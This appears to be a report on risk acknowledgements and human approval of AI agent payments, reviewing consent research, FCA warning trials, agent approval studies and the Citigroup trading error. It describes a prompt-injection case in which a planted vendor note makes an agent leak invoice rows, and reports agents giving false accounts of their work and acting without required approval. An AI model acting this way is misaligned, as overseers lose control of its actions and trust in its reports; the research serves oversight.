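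Her suggestion that the loss fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply has a precedent in card chips. The card industry made the party that had not adopted chips bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave that party a strong reason to upgrade. An acknowledgement that puts the whole loss of principal on Andy gives the provider a much weaker reason to improve its agent, because the provider loses only the fee and perhaps some reputation when the agent fails. Wagman doubts that the companies now writing payment protocols will fix this themselves, because each "would prefer the loss to land somewhere else".

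Wagman would still keep people involved in some decisions. Her ideal mandate includes conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", which is close to what IMDA recommends. PYMNTS's *i2c* (2026) reports that Matt Pearce of i2c, a payments company, expects human review of high-stakes exceptions to continue for another three to five years. A job that an underwriter has rejected would presumably be one of those exceptions.

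### Whether assigning losses to companies raises prices

Defenders of free choice reply that someone must pay for the losses that users no longer bear. Companies could raise prices or stop serving risky customers. Goodwin notes that banks may restrict or forbid using their cards and other payment credentials with AI agents. In the standard's simulation, far fewer users bought cover when the premium doubled.

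The size of this effect depends on the markup. Suppose the lens purchase has a 30% chance of failure. Without cover, Andy breaks even on average if the lens is worth about $1,286 to him. Full cover at a fair premium of $270 doesn't change that figure, because repaid losses offset the premium on average. Compulsory cover at that price would only make an existing cost visible. But if the underwriter charges $540, to pay its expenses and make a profit, the break-even point rises to about $1,671. A buyer who values the lens at $1,400 would then give up a purchase that was worth making without cover. The reply is strongest when no underwriter will quote a price at all, which is one of the situations that lead to the override.

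Protecting users can also attract customers. The US Consumer Bankers Association credits limits on consumers' liability with giving people the confidence to move to electronic payments, even though its members bear some of the losses. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* reports that the British government regards uncertainty over liability as a barrier to adoption. Some companies may accept losses voluntarily. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* reports that American Express has committed to back its card members' purchases when registered agents make them. People using agents that no company is willing to register would still be exposed to losses.

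### What evidence should change minds

This disagreement is partly about values. Someone who thinks Andy is entitled to make bad bets with his own money won't change their mind just because he makes them. But each view also relies on factual claims that researchers can check.

The three views depend partly on whether people understand what they sign. If most people who have just signed can't say how much they could lose, or if they override a 50% risk as readily as a 5% risk, defenders of free choice should stop calling the signature informed. If specific warnings work no better than a checkbox, supporters of conditions should stop trying to fix the problem with better wording. If people who see clear figures turn down the worst jobs, critics should concede that some signatures are meaningful.

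Understanding a risk in general doesn't guarantee that people can detect a bad payment. Green's objection would be much weaker if approvers released most of the good payments and few of the bad ones. Supporters of conditions expect people to check more carefully when prompts are rare, so they should reconsider if someone who sees two requests a month approves the same share of bad ones as someone who sees fifty a day. If overridden payments fail far more often than covered ones, the complaint that underwriters are too cautious is probably wrong.

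Overrides meant as rare exceptions may also become routine under the pressure of a deadline or a sales target, or because a provider has learned that its customers will sign the acknowledgement. This matters most to supporters of conditions, who want to reserve overrides for a few risky payments. If override rates climb even in organisations with strict written conditions, those supporters should favour hard limits, which no approver can lift at the moment of payment. Critics should worry less if rates stay low for years and most overrides correct mistaken refusals.

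The last dispute is about what happens when someone else bears the loss. Wagman's proposal assumes that a party that has to pay for failures will prevent more of them. If liable providers raise prices or withdraw while their agents fail as often as before, her supporters should reconsider who can prevent the harm. If failures fall and services remain affordable, defenders of free choice lose their best practical argument and have to rely on Andy's right to choose. Researchers should also check whether users become careless once someone else pays, because Andy might then pick the cheapest unknown dealer every time.

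## Whether people read and understand the risks they accept

The tests of the Agentic Risk Standard included no human participants. The best evidence on how people would treat its risk acknowledgement therefore comes from decisions they already make, such as accepting a software licence, clicking past a browser warning or buying an investment that could lose all their money.

Studies of these decisions measure whether people open the text, read it, understand it, and change their decision, and these four outcomes are easy to confuse. Andy can open the text without reading it, read it without understanding it, or understand it and sign anyway. He can also change his decision without understanding the text, perhaps because the form was tedious.

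### Contract terms

Online shoppers hardly ever open contract terms. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. The study tested a common defence of standard contracts, that a minority of careful buyers keeps sellers honest for everyone else. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Because comparing sellers online is so easy, Bakos and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is the work of reading and understanding the terms, not of getting to them.

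Showing people the terms doesn't ensure that they read them. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 people join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Its terms of service would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read, but participants spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms included clauses that allowed data sharing with employers and the US National Security Agency and took the user's first-born child as payment. Ninety-eight percent of participants missed these clauses. In a follow-up, 83% accepted terms that required them to hand over a kidney or another "redundant organ".

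The people who joined the made-up network risked no money, so they had less reason to be careful than someone about to risk $900. An acknowledgement of risk can also be a single sentence, but Andy's signature covers the hash of the whole agreement, which could easily be long enough for him to skip.

Terms that people skip can still affect them later. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) reports four studies of contracts formed through fraud, in which unread clauses had a significant and harmful psychological effect on consumers once they discovered the deception. This partly supports Elish's concern that people who think they are at fault may not use their legal rights. Andy might learn nothing from the terms when he signs but still feel bound by them after the money is gone.

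### Consent dialogs and browser warnings

In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell tested 12 versions of a typical consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People were less likely to consent when the dialog asked politely or had button labels that presented the decision as voluntary. The researchers suggest that licence agreements have trained people to accept, so the more a dialog looks like one, the more blindly people agree to it. The result is more worrying because users of a privacy tool presumably care more than most about what they consent to. An override screen could easily be designed as a paragraph of legal text above an "I accept" button, which would look a lot like a licence agreement.

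Browser warnings are much more effective. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied more than 25 million warnings shown to Firefox and Chrome users during ordinary browsing. Users continued past only a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past a third of Firefox's SSL warnings, which appear when a browser can't confirm that a connection is secure, but about 70% of Chrome's. Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning with visual cues that promoted the safe choice, and the share of users who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

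These figures measure decisions, and they can improve without people understanding the risks any better. A prominent button for the safe option works even on people who don't know what SSL is. People also usually lose little by leaving a suspicious website, whereas Andy would be giving up a lens he wants.

Designers can use the same methods to get more people to accept. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) reports a field experiment that randomly varied the cookie banners web users saw. With a neutral design, users accepted all cookies more than half the time. When the researchers put an option behind extra clicks, many users switched to whichever option was easier to reach. A wallet could therefore raise or lower its override rate by changing which button is easier to find, and the signed record would be the same in both cases.

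### What repetition does to attention

People also pay less attention to a warning each time they see it, which psychologists call habituation. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) measured this with eye tracking and with brain scans taken as participants viewed warnings on five consecutive days. Temple University (2017) describes the scan results as repetition suppression, meaning that the brain responds less when the same stimulus returns. Attention fell sharply over the week and recovered only partly between days. Warnings that kept changing their appearance held attention much better.

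The researchers then checked whether this affected behaviour. For three weeks, participants downloaded Android apps with permission warnings, some of them alarming. By the end, people who saw the standard design heeded the warnings substantially less. The decline was much slower among people who saw changing designs. An earlier paper, *From Warning to Wallpaper*, found the same advantage for changing designs in brain scans of 25 people and in the mouse movements of 80 people using their own computers. The samples are small, but the results were consistent across brain scans, mouse movements and app downloads.

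Seeing an override warning only twice a year might not spare Andy this problem, because people who are used to ordinary notifications can become less responsive to security warnings too, even when they consciously know the difference. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments on this effect, two of them in the field. The remedy that worked was to make warnings look different from notifications or require a different action. Andy may approve dozens of routine purchases with his fingerprint, so he could approve an override out of habit if he signs it the same way.

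### Accepting a total loss under British investment rules

The closest real parallel to Andy's signature is in Britain, where the financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), restricts the sale of high-risk investments. Its rules for cryptoassets resemble an override path with several extra steps. Before a firm can make a new customer a direct offer, it must show a warning that includes the customer's name and a link to a summary of the risks. The customer must sign a declaration that they are wealthy, experienced or a restricted investor, who agrees to put no more than 10% of their net assets into high-risk investments. The firm must wait at least 24 hours after the customer asks to see the offer before showing it. It must also test whether the customer knows enough to understand the product, and refuse anyone who doesn't.

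The FCA based parts of this approach on three online trials. *Beyond disclosure for high-risk investments* (Hayes, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2022) summarises the trials, which are unusually useful here because they tested separate parts of the process.

In *Going beyond ‘capital at risk’*, Delias, Farghly and colleagues (2022) showed 14,250 people mock advertisements for stocks and for either crowdfunding or cryptoassets. The control group saw the usual line, "Your capital is at risk", and about a third of them didn't notice any warning. More people noticed warnings in larger type on a red background, though up to 17% still missed every one. This design improved understanding of crowdfunding but not of cryptoassets.

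New warnings raised the average share of correct answers across six comprehension questions by 6 to 10 percentage points. They were large and red, included the sentence "You could lose all your money", and added that protection was unlikely if something went wrong. Versions that also appealed to fear or mentioned the investment's unpopularity did about as well as the plain one.

Each new warning had a link to a two-minute summary, which 48% of participants opened. Those who didn't open it did better than the control group on questions that the warning itself answered, but mostly not on the rest. People who skip links may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that anything Andy must know should be on the screen where he signs.

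The warnings affected decisions less than the designers might have hoped. Participants advised an imaginary friend who had saved £16,000 for a house deposit and planned to buy within a couple of years. Even with the most effective warnings, over 60% recommended putting some of the savings into the high-risk investment. The amounts were small, though. The control group recommended investing only about a tenth of the savings, and the cryptoasset warnings cut that amount by 26% to 33%. Someone who understands that an investment might go to zero can still reasonably risk a small sum. Andy can't limit his risk this way, because he can only release the whole $900 or cancel.

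Putting a warning on the high-risk investment also made stocks seem safer by comparison. The share of people who rated stocks at least 6 out of 10 for risk fell from 59% to as low as 46%. If a wallet shows warnings only after refusals, users may assume that a payment without a warning is safe.

**Tick boxes and pop-ups.** In the second trial, 4,008 people imagined investing £200 in a start-up. A short summary of the main risks, in question-and-answer form, raised correct answers by about 8 percentage points. Tick boxes and typed confirmations did not significantly improve scores further. The best version had a pop-up that addressed participants by name and displayed a prominent button for more information. It raised correct answers by 14 points, from roughly 54% to 68%, so people still got about a third wrong.

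The pop-up had its largest effect on whether people opened the additional information. About 59% of those who saw the pop-up did so, compared with 12% of the control group. In the tick-box version the figure was about 37%, significantly lower than for people who saw the same summary without boxes. The researchers suspect that people tick a box as soon as they see it and ignore the rest of the screen. An "I understand the risks" box could therefore make Andy less likely to look at the risks.

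**Signing a declaration.** The third trial, *To certify or not to certify* (Gilchrist, Hayes and colleagues, 2022), randomly assigned 8,094 people to versions of the form on which investors declare that they are wealthy or experienced enough for a high-risk investment. Participants who signed could invest a small sum of real money. Over 50% of those shown the usual form signed it, but in a separate survey of the same population, only 16% gave answers that would have made them eligible. Even if every eligible person signed, about 70% of the signed declarations were false.

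The researchers then added features one at a time, each version keeping the earlier ones.

| Feature added | Change in share signing, compared with the usual form |
|---|---|
| Yes/no boxes for each criterion | −5.2 points |
| A box for typing in evidence, such as income | −18.8 points |
| Simpler text | −18.3 points |
| A 15-second delay | −19.2 points |
| A page of risks, with "I accept" boxes | −16.0 points |

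Most of the improvement came from making people type in evidence, and less came from the yes/no boxes. After that, neither the delay nor the page of risks made a significant difference. That page is the nearest equivalent to Andy's acknowledgement, and its main visible effect was to make people leave. Participants who saw it were 23 percentage points less likely to finish than the control group, and the results in the table count everyone who left as not signing. Of those who stayed, just over half signed, compared with roughly 57% on the usual form. The people who stayed aren't a random sample, so this comparison is only suggestive, but accepting the risks doesn't seem to have persuaded many of them to reconsider.

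Even with the best versions, at least 33% of people signed, so about half of those declarations were still false. Presumably some signers misunderstood the criteria and others were willing to make a false declaration to reach the investment. Hayes and colleagues think typing an income may have worked because it makes a lie more explicit, but they note that it may have worked simply because it made signing harder.

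Together, the trials suggest that clear wording mainly helps people understand, and that requiring effort from them mainly changes their decisions. A prominent link or button gets people to open the details. None of the trials found that agreeing to a statement, by itself, improved understanding much.

### How the rules work with real customers

These were online experiments, and people may be more careful when their savings are at stake. But a firm that earns money from sales has a reason to make its warnings weak, which researchers do not. The FCA's *Assessing firms’ compliance with ‘back end’ cryptoasset financial promotions rules* (2024) describes what happened when firms had to build these steps themselves.

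All the firms in the sample imposed the 24-hour wait. But several gave customers no clear choice to leave at the end of it, or made that choice less prominent than the choice to proceed. Some let customers deposit money during the wait without explaining that withdrawing it would cost a fee. The review covers compliance and gives no figures on how many people changed their minds during the wait, so it doesn't establish whether the wait improves decisions. The wait applies only to new customers, so someone who completed the process last year can buy without waiting again.

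Firms weakened the declarations and tests more seriously. When a customer typed in a figure that didn't fit the chosen category, some apps displayed a message encouraging them to change it and kept no record of the original answer. This removes much of the value of typed evidence, the feature that changed behaviour most in the third trial. In some knowledge tests, "all of the above" was correct whenever it appeared. In another, the right answer was always much longer than the wrong ones. Some customers who claimed to hold a certificate of investment expertise had typed obvious jokes in place of the certifying firm's name, and firms had not checked.

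The override path gives providers a similar incentive to get Andy to proceed. But the standard has no knowledge test and no regulator like the FCA to inspect wallets and order their makers to fix the screens.

In *Cryptoasset Regulation and Consumer Decision-Making*, Belton, Sheth and colleagues (2025) asked 10,817 people to divide an imaginary £1,000 among cash and four investments, including Bitcoin. They told some participants that cryptoassets were unregulated and others that they were regulated, with varying amounts of detail. Hearing that cryptoassets were regulated increased demand for them. Some participants also read that they would have no access to the national compensation scheme and couldn't reclaim losses from operational failures. This warning helped, but many still didn't realise that they lacked certain protections.

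International Adviser's *FCA publishes landmark crypto rules* (2026) reports that a fuller set of crypto rules takes effect in Britain in October 2027, so the question is a practical one there. Partial protection could confuse Andy in the same way, because an override leaves his fee protected but not his principal. "You get your $2 back but not your $900" is easy to understand, but "escrow protection applies" could make him think all his money is safe.

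### Whether a short, rare and personal warning is different

Defenders of the acknowledgement can fairly object that a 15-minute contract is the wrong comparison, because Andy would see one short message about his own money at the moment he decides. The evidence supports part of this objection. Browser warnings stop many people, plain warnings about total loss raise understanding, and the personal pop-up was the best design in the FCA's second trial.

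*The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* proposes something similar, which would drop the expectation that consumers read everything. Sellers could enforce an unexpected and unfavourable term only if it appeared in a warning box with a standard border, with the most important terms first. To keep the box short, sellers would have to leave out any term that was at least as good as consumers expected. Under this rule, the box would include "if this fails, you lose all $900" but leave out the agreement's ordinary delivery terms.

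The message would have to stay rare, though, and that depends on how often underwriters and providers refuse. If most jobs done by agents have no cover, Andy could see the same warning every week. The message also has to be specific. The FCA's best warnings made clear that a total loss was possible, but Andy needs to know how likely it is too.

No one in the FCA's trials urged participants to continue. When a bank shows a scam warning before a transfer, the victim may have the scammer on the phone, explaining why the warning doesn't apply. A milder version of this problem could arise with AI agents. Andy's assistant found the lens and proposed the purchase, so if he asks it about the refusal, it may well defend its choice. The FCA's results therefore probably overstate how well warnings work when they compete with a confident recommendation.

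### Company approvers

Purchasing managers usually know the vocabulary, and experience seems to help somewhat. In the FCA's first trial, people who had never invested understood the risks less well than those who had. The second trial found no such difference, so the advantage may be small or depend on the product. Most participants in the trials were consumers with some investing experience at most, and none of the trials tested people whose job is to approve payments.

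Job titles and formal status are weak evidence of competence. British firms can treat some experienced clients as professionals, which can give them access to riskier products. The law firm Burness Paull reports that the FCA found firms accepting tick-box self-certification for this status, and a few offering clients incentives to claim it. A company could make the same mistake if it lists someone as an authorised approver after checking only their job title.

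Habituation probably affects approvers more than consumers because approving requests is part of their routine. An approver who handles 40 requests a day sees more in a week than Andy might see in years.

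## Whether people approving an agent's actions catch the bad ones

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found prompts for human approval in 15 of 21 agent systems in production as of April 2026. Like Andy's override, these prompts work only if a person can tell a bad action from a good one. Several studies from 2026 measured how well people do this. Most concern agents that handle files, email or code, so applying their results to payments takes some care.

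### A harmless step that completes a forbidden task

Some bad requests look fine on the approval screen. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note containing instructions that an attacker has planted. It copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor.

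The user has allowed the agent to send files and approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name is ordinary. The action breaks the user's rule only because of what the file contains, which depends on an earlier step that the prompt doesn't show. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request.

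Payments can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a purchasing manager tells an agent to spend at most $40,000 with a supplier this month, and the agent makes three requests, each for a separate $15,000 payment. Each request is well under the limit, but the third takes the total to $45,000. A manager who sees only the third request has no reason to refuse it.

### Four screens for the same decision

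Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better approval screen helps people catch unsafe requests. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each volunteer approved or denied 12 requests from an agent working on email and calendars, cloud documents or procurement, for a total of 960 decisions. Six of the 12 requests were unsafe.

The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action. The second interface added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done.

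The fourth, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the action's consequence. It quoted the user's restriction and put one statement directly above the buttons. In the invoice example, the statement was that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and the agent was about to send it to the auditor. Reviewers could open the events behind the statement, but the screen never labelled the action a violation.

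| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

With the conventional prompt, people approved legitimate requests far more often than unsafe ones, but they still approved more than half of the unsafe ones (66 of 120). Unsafe approvals fell to 39 with the log and 29 with the ledger, so most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence at all.

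The last step is the most interesting for designers because the log and the ledger contain identical facts, but its effect is the least certain. After adjusting for the task, its length and the order of requests, Hossain and colleagues estimate the difference at −7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −19.7 to 3.8. The ledger might therefore prevent many unsafe approvals or make them slightly more common.

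The interval is wide because only 20 people used each screen. Someone who is careless with one request is probably careless with the next, so 120 decisions by 20 people provide much less information than 120 decisions by 120 people. The raw gap between the two screens is ten approvals, and replacing two people who refused all six of their unsafe requests with two who approved all six would add 12 approvals to a screen's total.

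The ledger made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the log. They also made mistakes when the evidence was in plain view, approving 7 of 40 local violations with the ledger and 10 of 40 with the log.

The study has other limits. The volunteers were unpaid and risked no money of their own, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory because they did not preregister it (publish the plan before collecting data). Real users would also see far fewer bad requests. If only 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and the study's approval rates still held, replacing the conventional prompt with the ledger would stop about 3 more unsafe actions and about 58 more legitimate ones. The rates would probably change, though, because people who rarely see a bad request have less reason to look for one.

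### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, is one of the few deployed agents with published approval rates. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% that August. Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

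An approval rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers catch bad requests. If 30 of 1,000 requests are bad, a perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves the other 970, or 97%. A reviewer who approves 97% at random also approves 970, including about 29 of the bad ones. The unsafe approval rate, which is the share of bad requests approved, is 0% for the first reviewer and about 97% for the second. Calculating it requires knowing which requests were bad.

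To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's response. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, and the other 86.4% approved it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

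Anthropic was studying its own product, and the results support a change it wanted to introduce. The change was auto mode, in which an automated reviewer replaces most approval prompts, and that reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no files of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than real users. They knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, but they didn't know the test was about approvals.

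Anthropic's testers did much worse than the volunteers who used the conventional prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues. Those volunteers only had to review requests, half of which were bad, while Anthropic's testers were busy with other work and saw a single bad command. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to any one cause, but the results fit the worry that people miss a larger share of bad requests when those requests are rare.

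Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions where users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In an earlier test, the automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

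Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. This is encouraging for human review because it suggests that people engage more with a question about what the agent is trying to do than with one command in a long series. The 39% isn't a rate of catching danger, though, since someone who rejects a plan may simply want a different approach.

### Approval fatigue

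The decline over a session in Anthropic's test is consistent with approval fatigue, the tendency to approve without checking after many similar prompts, much as people get used to browser warnings. But fatigue can't be the main explanation for the testers' results, because they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Many of them seem not to have been checking closely from the start.

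For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who work with agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, about a third skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely, and another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

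These are self-reports from people the researchers reached through professional contacts and social media, and respondents may well overstate how careful they are. But many said they pay more attention to some requests than others, with 76.6% looking harder at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected requests.

Tired users can also turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. A company that counts only the prompts its employees answer would miss the actions an agent takes without asking.

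In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) found the same problem when they traced the causes behind 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. The reports cover confirmed harm, demonstrated attacks and flaws that had not yet hurt anyone. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Usually the user had let the agent run without asking (80 reports), rather than seeing a prompt and misjudging it. In 31 reports the prompt was uninformative, and some reports belong to both groups.

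The reports don't show how often approval fails, because people rarely complain publicly about a bad action they stopped. Users also don't bear most of the responsibility in these reports. The AI model's mistakes contributed to 168 reports, and failures of the surrounding software to 218.

### Prompts that leave out what matters

A careful reader can still approve a bad action if the prompt doesn't describe its effects. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation but runs whatever code the script contains. A payment prompt that shows only a payee and an amount has a similar weakness, because it omits what the money buys and on what terms. ChatGPT Wallet does better by showing the items as well as the total.

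When a prompt explains too little, a person can look to the agent's own account of what it is doing, but that account can be wrong. Zhong and colleagues examined reports of harm or attacks. Where they could tell how the agent reacted, it continued as if nothing had happened in 68% of the reports and gave a false account in 11%, for instance by inventing test results. One agent erased a file and right afterward reported that no problems had occurred.

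In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% of practitioners expressed doubt about whether agents do what they claim. Yet 67% try to understand an agent's work by checking its logs or reasoning trace, and the agent writes the reasoning trace itself.

Anthropic's automated reviewer sees the user's messages and the actions the agent wants to take, but not the agent's arguments for them. Anthropic withheld those arguments because it worried that the agent might produce persuasive rationalisations, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer did worse when it also saw the agent's messages and the results of the agent's actions.

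People approving an agent's actions rarely get information that doesn't depend on the agent's own account. The ledger that Hossain and colleagues designed provides it by taking its facts from a separate recorder. But people could come to trust the ledger too much, and the researchers have not yet tested whether reviewers notice when its summary is wrong.

Agents sometimes act without asking for approval, even when they are set to ask. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They saw the Claude chatbot create an email draft without asking, although it was set to "Needs approval". When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. A user relying on that setting would have believed that a person was reviewing every such action. An agent can also carry out a different action from the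 one a person approved, as a practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues discovered.

### Rules that users write in advance

If people tire of prompts, they could set rules beforehand instead. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent attempted 18 actions; 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them.

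One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. For a second group of 44, an AI model let some actions through and sent ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. Before the day began, the remaining 35 people wrote four rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The group that wrote rules blocked the smallest share of excessive actions, although Yan had expected the rules to give people stronger control. It blocked 97 of 245, or about 40%, compared with 59.6% in the group that decided everything and 53.9% in the group with automated review. After adjustment, the rule-writers' blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided everything (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than that of the group with automated review, but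 only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added some participants to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment. Without them, the gap with the group that decided everything was 25 points.

The rules failed mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which sent most decisions back to them during the day. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. In 56 cases, a participant's rule was "ask" even though they had said before the task that the agent should never take that action. They approved the action in 24 of those cases.

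It isn't clear why rule-writers approved more than the others. Perhaps writing rules made them feel protected, but Yan's design can't test this, and the rule-writers saw only the actions that their own rules sent back. Participants in all three groups reported high control, so their feeling of control didn't indicate how much they blocked.

The result matters for mandates that people sign in advance. Wagman's condition about nonrefundable purchases is an "ask" rule, so it protects the user only if they answer well when the agent asks. A "never" rule would have worked without further attention from the user, although in Yan's study such rules also blocked 11 necessary actions.

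### Tests with purchases

No published experiment seems to have had people approve an AI agent's payments with their own money at stake. The closest is Yan's simulated day, because two of the seven excessive actions were purchases the user hadn't requested. The table gives the share of people who approved each purchase when the agent asked.

| Unrequested purchase | Approved every action themselves | Automated review first | Wrote their own rules |
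|---|---|---|---|
| $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |

These approvals aren't necessarily mistakes. A traveller might want the $12 insurance, and nobody in the study paid for it. The figures measure how often people hold an agent to the task they gave it, not how often they spot a dishonest seller or a bad deal. People in the first group also took only about eight seconds per decision, and they might take longer if they were spending $900 of their own money.

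Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, study purchases more directly, but they ask what people would let an agent do rather than whether people catch its bad actions. Fifteen people played customers with given histories and judged clothing purchases and hotel bookings. For each, they chose whether the agent should not buy, confirm first or buy automatically. "Confirm first" was the most common answer, and answers depended on the price, the return policy and how much the agent knew about the product. Shimizu and colleagues also cite a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete the purchase.

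People evidently want to be asked, but the study doesn't test whether they would catch a bad purchase when asked. Its scenarios could be adapted to do so. One describes a steep, unexplained discount from a new seller with no ratings. Researchers could plant a similar offer among weeks of ordinary purchases, as Anthropic planted a dangerous command, and count how many people refuse it.

None of these studies told reviewers that an automated check had already rejected the action, so an experiment on overrides would need to do so. Knowing this could help reviewers a lot, because a refusal is unexpected and signals risk, and practitioners say they look harder at requests like that. It could also help little if refusals are frequent or come without reasons, as the Agentic Risk Standard permits.

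Andy's task is also harder in one respect than any task in these studies. The invoice file already contained the forbidden rows when the reviewer saw the prompt, and the planted command was already dangerous, so a more careful reviewer with better evidence could have caught both. But when Andy decides about the lens, a dealer who will fail to deliver may look exactly like one who will deliver, however closely he studies the screen.

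## How override paths have failed in banks, trading and hospitals

Unlike the reviewers in those studies, traders and doctors often know that an automated check has flagged a problem, because their software warns them about an order or a prescription and then lets them continue. Regulators, courts and medical researchers have examined some of these decisions in great detail. The bank cases are known because they went badly wrong, so they show how overrides fail but not how often. Hospital studies come closer to measuring how often overrides fail.

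### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk from a client's order. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that the order screen had one box for the dollar value of the sale and another for the number of units of a share index, and that the trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the software created $444 billion of orders across 349 stocks.

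The trader did check the total, but in a field that wasn't working properly that morning. That field normally multiplied the number of units by the price of the index. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. The trader, who expected to see 58 million, clicked "Execute". Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could click "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose to override without scrolling down. Some of the warnings came from hard limits, which the trader could not override and which blocked $248 billion of the orders. A final box then showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

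| What stopped the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits in the order software | 58 | $248 billion |
| Missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| The trader's cancellation at 09:10 | 42 | $24.6 billion |

By the time the trader cancelled the order, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Several European indices had dropped sharply for a few minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

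Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the mistaken orders by value, while the warnings that the trader could override stopped none. A hard limit on the total value of a basket would have stopped all of them, and Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. In 2022 that limit was $4 billion, about 69 times what the London trader meant to sell, so it would not have blocked the intended trade. London adopted the same limit 11 days after the accident.

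Making the trader accept the full risk would not have helped, because the trader believed the sale was worth $58 million and would have signed. Andy could make a similar mistake by misreading the amount in the agreement he signs.

### Three approvals for one Revlon payment

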